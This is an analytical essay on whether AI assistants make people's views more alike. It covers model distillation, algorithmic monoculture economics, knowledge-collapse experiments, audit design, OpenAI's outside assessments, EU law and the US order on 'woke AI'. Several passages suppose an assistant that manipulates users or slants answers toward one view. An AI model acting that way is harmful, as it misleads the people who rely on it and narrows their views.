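Shared training data and methods reduce variety among models. Fortier and colleagues traced models' favourite answers to pretraining, where companies use much of the same text. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, can add to the similarity. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found strong signs of it in most of the models it tested, but exceptions included Claude and Gemini. In a controlled test in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude using software tools. On one measure, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a second measure, it became more similar to both, so not all of the change was specific to Claude. The test covered only tool use, and distillation might affect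 models' values differently.

### Why everyone might choose the same adviser

Even when different advisers are available, people may all choose the most accurate one and end up worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this for two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

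In a simplified version, there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. An evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate either first or last. Each firm's own evaluator ranks that candidate first 60 percent of the time, independently of the other firm's, and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time. The table gives the chances of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| What the firms use | A firm with the algorithm | A firm with its own evaluator | Either firm |
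|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | – | 42% | 84% |
| One uses each | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | – | 80% |

A firm improves its chance of hiring the candidate by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The chance rises from 42 to 56 percent if the other firm uses its own evaluator, and from 36 to 40 percent if the other firm uses the algorithm. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a 40 percent chance instead of 42. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a firm's own evaluator, but when it overlooks the candidate, both firms miss the candidate.

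A second algorithm that is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes would raise the chance that someone hires the candidate to 96 percent. If the second algorithm overlooked the candidate in four fifths of the cases where the first did, the chance would be only 84 percent, the same as with two human evaluators. The benefit of a rival therefore depends on whether it makes different mistakes, which is less likely if both companies train on the same data.

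Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings err, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators but produces this trap. The conditions don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in some cases it helps. The losses in their numerical examples are small. In one, three firms each get an average value of 0.551 from a shared algorithm and would get 0.552 from separate evaluators. In another, the loss is about 4 percent.

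Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself, if every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. In the simplified example, the ratio is 92/80, or 1.15. They consider the result reassuring, but a source with a systematic bias can violate the condition, and the loss then has no fixed limit.

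The firms in these models all want the same candidates, so the argument applies most directly to questions with better and worse answers. It applies to values only by analogy, as in the earlier example of an assistant that leaves the same considerations out of every family's decision about a care home.

### Public, national and community models

Governments, universities and communities can develop assistants that companies have little reason to build, such as one for speakers of a small language. Swiss public institutions, for example, released Apertus, an openly documented model, in 2025. Supporters can cite opinion models in which even a small rival source preserves a minority view. They can also cite Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that assistants trained on input from people who know a topic make the shared opinion on it more accurate.

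*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) provides experimental support. Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After the first round of training, they repeatedly pooled the text the copies generated, shuffled it and retrained the copies on equal shares. They then tested how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

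The single model did best at first because it learned from all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models had the best average performance. Sixteen models started badly and improved. Several models still did better than one when the researchers replaced a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round. Their advantage grew with larger models, though even these were far smaller than commercial assistants. The researchers also split the text at random instead of by community, and they measured how well models predicted text, not how much opinions varied. The experiment therefore supports using several models to preserve information, but provides little evidence about values.

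National models could preserve differences between countries, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that most variation in political attitudes lies within countries. If everyone in a country used the same national assistant, it could still narrow the differences between that country's communities. A government might also use its assistant to favour its own views. Community models avoid some of these problems, but people will use them only if they are good enough to compete with commercial assistants.

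### What an audit would have to measure

An audit for convergence needs data on assistants' answers, on who uses the assistants and for what, and on users' values. Outsiders can collect the answers themselves. After each update, they could give every major assistant the same dilemmas from users with opposite leanings, to see whether the assistants' answers were becoming more alike.

To find out whether an assistant had made people's values more alike, researchers would need the repeated surveys and comparison group described earlier, and would have to measure the spread of values as well as the average. Linking survey answers to records of use would also require users' consent and the cooperation of the company that holds the records.

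A company could create a comparison group by choosing at random which users get an update first. Researchers could survey both groups beforehand and again several months later. This would measure only the effect of the update, not the effect of using the assistant at all.

The choice of measure also matters, because an audit of form alone can overstate convergence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined computer programs that people submitted before and after ChatGPT's release. Programmers quickly converged on 42 as the arbitrary starting number for random calculations, and their code became more alike in form, but the study found no comparable narrowing in meaning.

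Outside assessors had begun to gain access to OpenAI by late 2026, but for other purposes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. One of them, the research organization Transluce, will work on site for six weeks. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and will share its findings publicly, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

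Independent scrutiny of those tests is useful, and a test for manipulation might catch an assistant that pushes users toward a view. But this work doesn't track users' opinions over time, and six weeks would be too short to detect slow change. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

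### European law

Two EU laws are relevant to assistants' influence over opinion. The AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined whether these laws cover AI that slants the posts it edits or explains, and concluded that the slant is problematic but legal.

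| Rule | What it covers | Why a slant probably escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation | Developers must document how they train and test general-purpose models | It is unclear whether they must test for a slant |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks | Slanted edits probably don't reach the threshold |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Strict rules apply to systems intended to influence elections or votes | Influencing votes isn't the stated purpose of these tools |
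| AI Act, labelling | Organizations must label some AI-generated text that informs the public | Platforms seldom publish such text themselves, and editorial review can remove the duty |
| DSA, systemic risk | Very large services must assess and reduce risks to rights, civic discourse and elections | Researchers haven't established that the slant causes such harm |

Much of the AI Act now applies, though their paper describes it as not yet in force. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and most others since August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems intended to influence elections start in December 2027, and the whole Act should apply by August 2028.

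The analysis by Tsirtsis and colleagues also doesn't cover the European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

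It is unclear whether these duties cover the many ChatGPT conversations that don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. But the DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including ordinary chat among them. They add that the DSA names media pluralism as a concern, so OpenAI's assessment should cover which news sources ChatGPT cites. However, users could read many different sources and still grow more alike in their values.

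The designation will also help researchers because, once the duties apply, vetted researchers can request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Other researchers gain a right to publicly accessible data, which won't include private conversations. Researchers studying convergence would still have to persuade the authorities that their work concerns a systemic risk.

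Critics disagree about whether European law regulates too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the 2026 amendment only postponed the problem. Tsirtsis and colleagues consider both laws too weak and doubt that the EU will enforce them effectively, given opposition from large technology companies. The DSA's duties for ChatGPT haven't started, so there is no evidence yet on whether they affect its influence on opinion.

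### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts, obtain documentation from vendors and give users a way to report violations. The order doesn't regulate the assistants that companies offer the public.

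The argument for the order is that people of all political views pay for government software and depend on the agencies that use it, so the government shouldn't buy tools that favour one side. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, which lends some support to the concern about a shared slant but doesn't show that developers intended one. The order also lets vendors show that they comply by disclosing a model's instructions. If vendors made these public, they would help outside auditors. After X published Grok's instructions, researchers were able to trace its slant on abortion to one guideline.

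The main difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as neutral. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, which critics regard as taking a side. A government definition could also spread beyond government, because a company may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers. Suppose three assistants give answers at 3, 5 and 8 on a scale, and their developers move them to an official midpoint of 5. Users could still choose among three companies but would get the same answer from each. European regulators could cause the same problem if they treated one standard balanced answer as the way to reduce risk.

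Researchers could test for this by comparing how much vendors' answers differed before and after the guidance took effect. They would also need to compare questions the guidance affects with questions it doesn't, because answers might have grown more alike for other reasons, such as shared training data.
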